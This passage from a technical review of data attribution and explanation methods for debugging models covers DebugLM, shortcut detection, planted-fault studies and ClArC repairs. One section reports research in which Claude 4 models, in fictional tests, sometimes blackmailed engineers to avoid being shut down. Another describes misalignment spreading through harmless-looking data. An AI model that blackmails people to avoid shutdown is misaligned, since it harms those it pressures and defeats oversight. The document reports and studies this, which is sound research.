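Some behaviours may not trace back to a small set of training examples. Nautiyal also cites Blank and colleagues (2026), who found that the causes of sycophancy were spread so widely through a preference dataset that a probe couldn't filter them out without removing much of the data. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues' model already scored high on flattery before DPO, and even strong reward shaping only brought the score back to about that level.

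### DebugLM

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to tag its responses with their source datasets, which avoids having to search for the sources afterwards. Each dataset gets its own tag. Training uses every example in two forms, the original and a copy with a debug marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the response. When a developer later adds the marker to a prompt, the model outputs a tag after its response.

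The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, including medical conversations, questions about invented authors and questions about hazardous knowledge. On held-out examples, the models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. A separate small model trained only to classify responses by dataset scored 98% to 99%.

That comparison raises doubts about what the tag means. The separate classifier had no part in producing the responses, so it must have relied on their topic or style, and DebugLM could be doing the same. Mo and colleagues argue against this with a test in which the models answered multiple-choice questions with only the letter of an option. DebugLM still identified the source, while the outside methods failed. But those methods had only the letter to work from, whereas DebugLM also had the question as input.

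To test causation, a developer would remove a dataset, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour associated with that dataset's tag disappears. Even then, a tag would identify only a whole dataset. In the Olmo 3 case, it would have pointed to Dolci, which the researchers already knew. Tags are probably most useful when a developer combines many datasets and wants to know where to start.

The tags also allow a quick remedy. A developer can train the model further so that, when a dataset's tag is put before a prompt, the model refuses the request if it belongs to that dataset. In tests, the model refused nearly all such requests and almost no others.

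### Repetition and distracting text

Facts are easier to trace than behaviours because researchers can invent a fact and know exactly which documents a model learned it from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts to build the Controlled Attribution Benchmark in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a model invented functions that each return one fixed value, then asked for a function's output in wording that none of the training documents about that function used. If the model learned the fact from $N$ documents, a method's recall is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top $N$.

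The influence-based method TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 with one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50 differently worded documents per fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors, documents that were phrased like the question but described an irrelevant function, reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's too.

Repetition should lower each document's score, just as one copy of a duplicated typing error has little effect on its own, but it shouldn't push those documents below irrelevant ones. Yu and colleagues traced this misranking to how the methods score words. The evidence for a fact is in a few tokens (words or parts of words), and averaging over the whole document dilutes it.

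The usual loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, whose slope in $p$ is $-1/p$. The alternative they tested, the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has a slope of $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. The two gradients therefore differ by a factor of $1-p$:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\Bigl(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Bigr).$$

At $p=0.99$ the usual gradient is 1% of the alternative, and at $p=0.2$ it is 80%. The usual gradient therefore gives the least weight to the tokens the model has learned best, which may be the ones that state the fact.

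Changing the loss and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens work best together. These recalls are for the simplest gradient method, with 50 documents per fact and distractors.

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across several methods and versions of the dataset, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also improved results on an older benchmark of real facts, where the researchers checked the results by retraining. In the invented data, however, keyword search did well throughout because each function had a unique name. An analyst tracing a fact should try keyword search first, though it is less likely to help with tracing flattery, which has no distinctive keyword.

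### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, called rollouts, and a reward determines which of them it learns from. Nautiyal tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a behaviour. He first used a short round of supervised training to teach a model with 1.5 billion parameters to link one nonsense word to another. During reinforcement learning, he then gave a bonus to some early rollouts that contained the second word, so that the model learned to produce it in response to the first.

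The bonus strengthened the behaviour, so there was a cause to find. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the boosted rollouts made the word 15 to 35 percentage points less common in the test responses, while leaving out the same number of random rollouts changed nothing.

About 40% of the attribution methods' top-ranked rollouts were boosted, compared with 9% by chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour, did about as well. The algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all get the same reward. Bonuses create differences in reward, so they make gradients larger. Among the steps where the model had learned something, every method was close to chance, partly because all rollouts from one step shared a single gradient.

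Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout. After correcting for response fluency, he got scores of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 for three training runs, where 0.5 is chance. When he generated new responses from the second model, its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The scores varied enough across training runs and sampled responses that a single experiment could have led to a report of either success or failure.

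In all three runs, the gradient of the nonsense word itself did point in the expected direction, but only when he measured the target in real responses and not in an artificial one. This fits Yu and colleagues' findings, since in both cases averaging over a long text hides the effect of a few informative tokens.

### Traits that the text does not show

All of these methods assume that the responsible data has some detectable connection to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning* describes a case where a person reading the data would find no such connection. A "teacher" model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread the same way through data that looks harmless.

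A record of where the data came from can reveal such a cause, because the effect occurs only if the teacher and student share the same base model. Reading the data or searching it for keywords would miss it. An analyst who suspects this effect could regenerate the data with an unrelated model and retrain. If the trait disappears, the teacher is the likely source. The last row of the table for OLMo 2 shows that removing data by source can work even when nobody has identified the bad examples.

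### Anthropic's account of blackmail

Companies that keep their training data private sometimes publish their own explanations of model behaviour. In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In a statement quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic later wrote that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...".

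*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the statement, considers three explanations for the behaviour: that safety training had accidentally rewarded it, that other training had caused it, or that safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The researchers favour the third. Further reinforcement learning didn't make the behaviour worse, which counts against the first two.

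The gap in the safety training is the best-tested part of the explanation. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the blackmail scenarios the model acted on its own with software tools. Misbehaviour fell substantially when the researchers added tool descriptions to the training conversations and varied the instructions, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

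The evidence about pretraining is more indirect. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as it might if it were continuing a story about some other AI. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But this doesn't identify the cause, because the new stories could improve behaviour wherever the old behaviour came from. A direct test would repeat pretraining without the stories about evil AIs. The news site Silicon Canals issued a correction in October 2026 because it had reported the science-fiction explanation as proven.

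The same research also shows that training can reduce misbehaviour in a test without removing its cause. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for that behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, matched the best results on the test scenarios and did better on a broader assessment.

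## Controlled tests of whether explanations reveal faults

Most of the faults described so far are known because somebody noticed them, so they show that an explanation can reveal a fault, but not how often people study an explanation and miss one. To measure that, researchers plant a known fault in a dataset or model and check whether the explanations reveal it, or whether people looking at them find it. They also need a sound model for comparison, because a method that flagged every model would catch every planted fault.

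### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo and colleagues ran an influential set of these tests in 2020. They pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of the backgrounds alone, so it had learned to use the background to classify the animals.

They compared heatmaps from 15 methods with maps of where the attribution should fall, using the structural similarity index. For two image patches $a$ and $b$, this is

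$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ is covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. So do two blank patches, because only the constants remain, and two mostly blank heatmaps can therefore get a high score.

One comparison scored each method's heatmaps against a reference based on that method's own heatmap for the background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps can identify this fault. Another comparison used a reference that gave full weight to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two below 0.08. One of those two, VarGrad, had the highest score in the first comparison, probably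 because its heatmaps are mostly blank.

More seriously, the test included no heatmaps of the same pictures from a network without the fault. A method that highlights any sharp edge would mark bamboo stems whether or not the network used them, as happened with Clark and colleagues' watermark.

Heatmaps were worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared two networks' heatmaps for the same training picture, where one network had learned the correct label and the other the wrong one. The heatmaps' similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. Influence functions looked more promising in a small check on 50 examples. An analyst following their ranking would have had to inspect 11% of the training set on average to reach a mislabelled picture, compared with about half in random order.

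To imitate a coding error, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the top layer. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed when the upper layers were random. These methods alter the rules for passing the output score backwards and keep mainly positive contributions. They can't reveal a fault in a layer that doesn't affect their heatmaps.

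The last test used unfamiliar inputs. The researchers produced heatmaps for pictures of clothing using a network trained on clothing and networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. For plain gradients, the similarity between the clothing network's heatmaps and the others was between 0.57 and 0.70, although their pixel rankings were uncorrelated. The garment's outline presumably shows up in every heatmap, so a person judging by eye could accept an explanation from a network never trained on clothing.

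### How 54 people judged the models

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures with the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

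Participants firmly rejected a model with a random top layer, a model trained on wrong labels and a model applied to unfamiliar breeds. Most said they did so because the predictions were wrong. They hardly needed the heatmaps, so this result doesn't show that the heatmaps were useless. The wrong-label model was especially easy to reject because the researchers had randomised all of its training labels, not just 10%.

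Only the model with a shortcut made correct predictions. In both the training pictures and the pictures that participants saw, each breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs and a waterfall for Saint Bernards. The table shows the mean ratings.

| Heatmap method | Sound model | Model with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad (average gradient over noisy copies of the picture) | 3.77 | 1.98 |
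| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The median rating fell from 4 to 2 for the first two methods and stayed at 3 for integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues stress that ratings of the faulty model varied widely and that some people still recommended it. But this was the only condition in which the heatmaps had information to add, and two of the three methods seem to have helped. This is uncertain because no group rated the models without heatmaps, and a pug pasted onto a highway may look suspicious anyway. The researchers also note that people may rely more on explanations when they can't judge the predictions themselves.

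### Testing for faults that the analyst does not suspect

In the bird and dog test, the researchers knew which signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, considered an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They planted three signals, each tied to one class: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They used X-rays of hands (to predict age group), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and pictures of dogs.

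To confirm that a model $f$ relied on the signal for class $j$, they added the signal to pictures that the model had put in other classes and measured how often its answer changed to $j$:

$$P\bigl(f(x\text{ with signal})=j\ \big|\ f(x)\ne j\bigr).$$

They called a model faulty if this was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compared heatmaps in three ways. "Gradient methods" in the table means plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

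| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on pictures with the signal, against a map that marks only the signal | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound models on ordinary pictures | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
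| False alarm | Faulty and sound models on pictures with the signal | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

The heatmaps located the tag reasonably well but not the blur. The results for stripes resembled those for the tag.

The cause-for-concern measure is for the case where an analyst doesn't know the signal and has only pictures without it. A high score means the faulty model's heatmaps look like a sound model's, so the analyst wouldn't notice the fault from them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably detect unknown signals. But on their own scale, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The gradient methods scored at most 0.42, so their heatmaps differed considerably between the two models. Guided backpropagation scored higher, but it hardly responds to a network's upper layers and might give similar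 heatmaps for almost any pair of models.

The low scores don't show that the heatmaps would warn anyone, either, because there is no baseline for how similar the heatmaps of two sound models usually are. If sound models trained with different random seeds also had a similarity of only 0.4, the shortcut had no detectable effect on the heatmaps. If they typically scored 0.8, the shortcut did have an effect, though an analyst with only one model might not recognise it. The researchers trained five models for each condition, so they could have supplied this baseline by comparing the sound ones with each other.

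The evidence about false alarms is stronger. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the sound model's heatmaps for tagged pictures with the map that marks only the tag. With plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the sound model scored 0.56 and the faulty one 0.65. On the dog pictures, the sound model scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. Across all four methods and three datasets, the faulty model scored only 0.08 higher on average. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag, even when the analyst already suspects it.

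The researchers also tested TCAV, a method for checking whether a model uses a concept the analyst has named. The analyst supplies pictures that show the concept. TCAV then finds the corresponding direction in the network's internal activity and measures how strongly a class's score responds to it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with few false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between faulty and sound models. An automatic version, which cuts pictures into segments and treats these as concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures tried.

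Influence functions gave high ranks to training pictures that contained the signal, but only when the analyst started from a test picture that also contained it. The top-ranked pictures also came from the test picture's own class more often for a faulty model than for a sound one, which could make the faulty model look more trustworthy.

### How 200 people judged the models

In the user study, Adebayo and colleagues told only some of the 200 participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

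| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective for the uninformed participants because none led them to reject the faulty model, which is a demanding standard. All three kinds of explanation lowered these participants' median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, differences the paper marks as statistically significant. Influential training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much, so they only made people more sceptical in general. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model's rating stayed at 4, so these two seem to have raised some doubt about the faulty model specifically, though not enough to stop anyone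 from deploying it.

Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the told group without explanations rated the faulty model above the sound one, so a one-point difference should be interpreted cautiously. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) writes more mildly that current methods "struggle to detect a model's reliance on spurious signals". That wording fits the ratings better than "ineffective".

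### The case against using explanations for discovery

Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut the analyst already suspects but can't reveal an unknown one. Some premises of their argument are better supported than others.

One is that the analyst has no reason to look at inputs that contain the shortcut. This is realistic for an outside auditor who receives a model and a few clean pictures. But a model can learn a shortcut only from training data that contains it, so an analyst with the training data can explain those inputs too. Clustering removes the need to guess which inputs matter, as it did with the aeroplane padding. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* likewise argues that an audit should not require anyone to mark the shortcut beforehand and should draw its evidence from the whole dataset. However, the evidence that clustering works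 comes mainly from case reports, and its scores were only partly reliable in the controlled test with coloured digits.

The argument also depends on inputs without the shortcut giving no warning. The cause-for-concern scores don't establish this, and a test with a planted fault is a counterexample. Bacha and George trained a network on pictures in which a patch identified sheep, and the network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of such a mistake couldn't mark the patch, because the picture had none, but the most influential training images were sheep with the patch. This controlled test required a wrong prediction to start from, and an analyst would still have to notice what the influential images had in common.

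Another premise is that people fail to recognise an unknown fault even when an explanation shows it. The heart-rate curve in the pneumonia model is evidence against this, because its flat stretch revealed a fault that earlier users of the data had missed. But this is also a case report, and the researchers were experienced at reading such curves.

Finally, the argument depends on the participants being typical of people who debug models. Only 51 of the 200 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The participants judged a model from a few pictures and explanations, without exploring its training data. Experts who could explore that data might do much better.

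### Data scientists with the raw table

In 2020, for *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a notebook with a table of incomes, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six people used an additive model with plots of its curves, and five used SHAP with boosted trees. The researchers had planted four faults in the table's columns.

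| Planted fault | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| The same government job appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |

The participants noticed a fault 11 times out of 44 chances, even though each question named the affected column and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They did better on two more general problems. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

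The false ages produced a large spike at 38, much like the dip at the average oxygen ratio in the intensive-care data. One participant saw the spike and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. These results give little support to the reply that experts with raw data would do much better. But the study was small and had no group without explanation tools, so it can't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

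Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or model, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. People who used the additive model read the plots more accurately than those who used SHAP.

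*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of tabular data, also found that explanations raised confidence more than performance. The study collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw the model's score alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions, but three raised the odds of greater confidence by 49% to 58%. The largest increase came from the version that accounts for correlations between features.

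Those models had no planted faults, so the study tests decisions about single cases, not debugging. Its accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Still, an explanation that makes people more confident without making them more accurate could easily discourage them from investigating.

Bad explanations may be worse than none. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. The paper describes experiments with 1,150 online participants, one of which used a deliberately biased network for telling huskies from wolves. User studies of debugging tools can also be too small or measure the wrong thing. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four of its participants preferred the new tool to an older one on every criterion, but their preference doesn't show that they found more faults with it.

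### Detectors with measured false alarms

Some newer methods search for shortcuts automatically instead of relying on a person to notice something odd. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both an image and a text. It measures how much each prediction depends on the image, on the text and on their interaction, then flags inputs with an unusual mix of the three. At one threshold, the method detected 81.0% of planted text shortcuts, with false-positive rates of 4.4% and 6.7% on two datasets. The reference data included a few examples of each shortcut, so the method had some prior exposure to them.

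How useful such rates are depends on how common the shortcut is. Suppose a detector flags 81% of inputs with a shortcut and 6.7% of those without. If a fifth of all inputs contain it, the proportion of flagged inputs that do is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.81}{0.2\times0.81+0.8\times0.067}\approx75\%.$$

If only one input in a hundred contains it, the proportion falls to about 11%, so an analyst would have to inspect about nine flagged inputs to find one real example.

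False alarms about whole datasets matter more when someone is deciding whether to trust a model at all. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) trained models on datasets with and without planted shortcuts. Its method flagged none of the clean datasets and identified the shortcut in 79% of the altered ones.

For text, *UNMASK* (2026) screens suspected cues by looking at training examples in which the cue is present but the label contradicts it. Suppose a director's name usually appears in positive film reviews. Among 200 negative reviews that mention him, the model calls 40 positive (20%), while among 2,000 negative reviews that don't, it calls 160 positive (8%). With $\bar p=200/2200$ as the overall rate,

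$$z=\frac{0.20-0.08}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac1{200}+\frac1{2000}\right)}}\approx5.6,$$

which is far too large to be chance. The comparison group protects against the kind of false alarm that heatmaps raise about unused watermarks. But the screen fails if the cue never appears with the wrong label, because there are then no examples to test, and it may miss a shortcut if the model has memorised its training data. Passing the screen doesn't prove that the cue itself is responsible, so *UNMASK* follows it with edited texts.

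*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes finding spurious correlations as a significant challenge for interpretability. Sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the shortcuts are simple and may help uncover mislabelled examples, but they often fail on data unlike the training data.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

A planted fault is often cruder than a real one. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests on text for covering only extreme cases and builds a dataset with milder shortcuts. The same criticism applies to tests that paste every bird onto a sky or require a tag to change at least 85% of a model's answers. A strong shortcut should be easier to detect than one that affects a few predictions, so an explanation method's failures in these tests are probably more informative than its successes.

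Some tests vary the strength of the fault. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images in steps of ten percentage points, with a different colour for each class, and trained a classifier at each level. Its explanations tracked the classifiers' growing reliance on the block, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) provides a benchmark of 130 vision models with 18 types of planted reliance, all adjustable in strength. Some of the planted reliances are deliberately unnatural, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the suit, so a tool can't succeed just by guessing common biases.

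Planted faults can also help an analyst choose an explanation method, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. A common test deletes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, give an example in which deleting a random 20% of the words in a piece of code lowered the prediction by 88 percentage points, while deleting the words chosen by either of two explanation methods lowered it by 72. They instead plant a trigger and save copies of the network as it learns to respond to it. A good method should highlight more of the trigger as the trigger's effect grows. In one example, the correlation between the two was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. He, Chen and colleagues report that the methods that do well on their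 tests are also better at detecting shortcuts.

*XAI-Units* (2025) provides synthetic tabular data and handcrafted models for which the correct attributions are known. It can show when a method gives wrong attributions, but it doesn't test whether an analyst who sees a correct plot would question a spike at age 38.

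## Confirming a cause and repairing it

Unless researchers planted the fault themselves, they don't know the cause of an odd attribution in advance, and several possible causes usually fit. Suppose a model of hospital readmissions gives a large negative attribution to one clinic's code. The clinic may treat healthier patients, record their weights in pounds, or discharge them to an area where another hospital handles any readmissions, which are then missing from the data. Each possibility is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by changing the data, which should produce different results depending on the cause.

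### Tests that can confirm a cause

The quickest test changes the input and leaves the model alone. Anders and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a suspected signal by adding it to inputs that don't have it:

$$S=\frac1{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}\lVert f(h(x))-f(x)\rVert,$$

where $X^-$ is the set of clean inputs and $h$ adds the signal. Adding a signal is usually easier than removing it, because nobody can recover the pixels under an opaque watermark. It helps to paste an unrelated mark of the same size as a control, since any foreign patch can disturb a network. If only the suspected signal changes the predictions, the heatmap wasn't highlighting something the model ignores. But this test can't show which training examples taught the model to respond to the signal.

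To test whether the training data caused the unexpected attribution, the investigator corrects the suspect rows, retrains the model and recomputes the attribution, then repeats the test with those rows removed instead. For example, if converting one clinic's weights to kilograms restores the expected attribution, the units were the problem. If only removing that clinic's patients restores it, the patients themselves probably differ from those at other clinics.

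Removing any rows changes a model slightly, so the investigator should also remove random control sets with the same size and labels as the suspect set. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients died and the 100 suspect rows are all deaths. Removing them lowers the death rate from 10% to 9.1%, while removing 100 rows at random leaves it at about 10%. The control rows should therefore come from the other deaths. With 19 control sets, the suspect set has a one-in-20 chance of producing the largest change by luck.

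The most demanding test uses new data collected without the defect. In one experiment by Delzer and Bender, a network had to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background nearly always matched the answer. The network got 97.5% of held-out pictures right when the background followed the same pattern, but only 51.1% when the background was uninformative. Testing on new data can show that a repair works only on the old data. But new data can also differ from the old in other ways, so it is weaker evidence about which defect caused the problem.

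All the retraining tests need several random seeds. A developer of autonomous vehicles interviewed for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) said that training the same model on the same data can give different results, which makes it hard to tell whether a bug is fixed. Suppose an attribution moves from −0.30 to −0.12 after a correction, and retraining alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.10. The change is only 1.3 times its standard error with one run before and one after, but four times its standard error with ten runs of each.

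### How a wrong diagnosis survives

Removing a shortcut can make a model rely on a correlated substitute. In a linear model with two standardised features, dropping $x_1$ and refitting changes the coefficient of $x_2$ to

$$\beta_2'=\beta_2+\rho\,\beta_1,$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. If a watermark has a coefficient of 1, the background has a coefficient of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9, the background's coefficient rises to 1.0. The watermark's attribution disappears, and an analyst who checks nothing else will report a successful repair.

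This may have happened with the speech recordings described earlier, where classifiers did just as well after the researchers equalised the loudness. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, cites a finding by Li and others that reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. It therefore makes sense to recompute every feature's attribution after a repair and test cases in which none of the suspected signals is informative.

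An attribution can also return to normal while the model's behaviour stays the same. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical columns, penalising the attribution of $x_1$ can turn the model $2x_1$ into $2x_2$. The attribution of $x_1$ falls to zero, but no prediction changes. Anders and colleagues warn that repairs based on such penalties have no general guarantee, because other researchers have manipulated models to produce almost arbitrary heatmaps without changing their predictions.

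Experiments on images support the same conclusion. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested training methods that use masks to mark the regions an expert considers important. The methods improved accuracy when the test images differed from the training images, but larger shifts of the heatmaps towards the marked regions did not reliably come with larger improvements. A normal-looking heatmap is therefore poor evidence of a repair, and the investigator needs to measure accuracy on cases where relying on the shortcut would give the wrong answer.

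### Choosing a repair

Nguyen and colleagues also surveyed 31 developers, who debugged a bird classifier and a loan model in a mock-up of a debugging tool. The tool showed how a model's mistake would change if they removed some training examples, changed their labels, or gave them ten times the weight as a stand-in for collecting more data like them. Participants chose extra weight in 39% of cases, removal in 38% and new labels in 23%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

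Their choices depended on what they thought had caused the mistake. The causes they suggested were wrong labels, unfinished training, a spurious correlation, classes that overlap or have similar features, too little variety, class imbalance and a small dataset. Those who suspected too little variety often wanted to collect or generate specific new examples. Those who suspected wrong labels could correct the labels, remove the mislabelled examples or fix the labelling process for future data. In the interviews, developers also mentioned outdated records and values in the wrong units.

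The table matches common causes with repairs and adds a result that would count against each diagnosis.

| Suspected cause | Repair | Evidence against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or unit | Correct the record | The pattern remains after the correction |
| Wrong labels | Relabel, and fix the labelling process | Independent annotators confirm the old labels |
| Misleading code or ratio | Recode the feature | The pattern survives a different coding |
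| Leaked column | Drop it | Database staff confirm that the value is available at prediction time |
| Missing kinds of case | Collect or generate them, or give existing ones more weight | Adding ordinary cases helps just as much |
| Shortcut in data that nobody can replace | Penalise reliance on it, or suppress it inside the model | Adding the signal to clean inputs changes nothing |

Dropping rows also loses the good information in them. If most pictures have an artefact, Anders and colleagues suggest discarding the ones without it instead, because an artefact that appears in every picture can't help distinguish the classes.

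Some survey participants tried every option and submitted the one with the largest performance gain. This is risky when the test data contains the same shortcut as the training data, because a repair that removes the shortcut may lower the test score. Participants also preferred to look at groups of training examples; none chose to see only one, and 64% chose ten, the maximum. Groups help in investigating shortcuts because a single example rarely reveals one.

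### Class Artifact Compensation

Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) to repair networks that have already learned a shortcut. The analyst starts with pictures from a single class, labelled by whether they contain the artefact. Using one class keeps real differences between classes from being mistaken for the artefact. The analyst then picks a layer of the network and finds the direction $v$ in its activity that separates pictures with the artefact from those without it. Anders and colleagues found $v$ with a linear classifier, while a later version uses the difference between the two groups' average activity, a method also used to find directions in language models.

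With $v$ scaled to length 1, the method inserts a step that replaces the layer's activity $a$ with

$$h(a)=(I-vv^\top)\,a+vv^\top z.$$

ClArC sets the activity along $v$ to that of a reference point $z$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. In projective ClArC (P-ClArC), $z$ is the average of the clean pictures, so the artefact disappears. In augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), $z$ is the average of the pictures with the artefact, so every picture appears to have it.

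Suppose a network scores smiles as $2a_1+a_2$, where $a_1$ measures a watermark, $a_2$ measures the mouth, and a positive score means "smiling". An unsmiling face with a watermark has $a_1=5$ and $a_2=-2$, so it scores 8 and is misclassified. P-ClArC sets $a_1$ to the clean value of 0, which changes the score to −2 and corrects the error. A-ClArC sets $a_1$ to 5 for every face, so this face would score 8 even without the watermark. With A-ClArC, the network therefore needs further training, during which only the mouth can separate the classes.

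Both versions depend on estimating the direction correctly. If the estimate is tilted towards the mouth, for example $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$ instead of $(1,\,0)$, P-ClArC changes the weights from $(2,\,1)$ to $(0.24,\,-0.32)$. A smile then lowers the network's score for smiling, and the watermark still raises it.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) retrains the network with a penalty instead of inserting a step:

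$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\,(\nabla_a f\cdot v)^2.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a f$ describes how the output responds to small changes in activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the smile example, with the correct $v$, the penalty is $2^2\lambda=4\lambda$, and training lowers it by reducing the watermark's weight. The penalty can apply to only some classes, which is useful when a cue is a shortcut for one class but legitimate for another. In a deep network, though, a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore a large change such as a bold watermark.

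### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

ClArC needs someone to identify the shortcut first. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method without this requirement, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It uses an image generator to make a small, realistic edit to each picture so that the model's answer changes. A teacher then judges whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.

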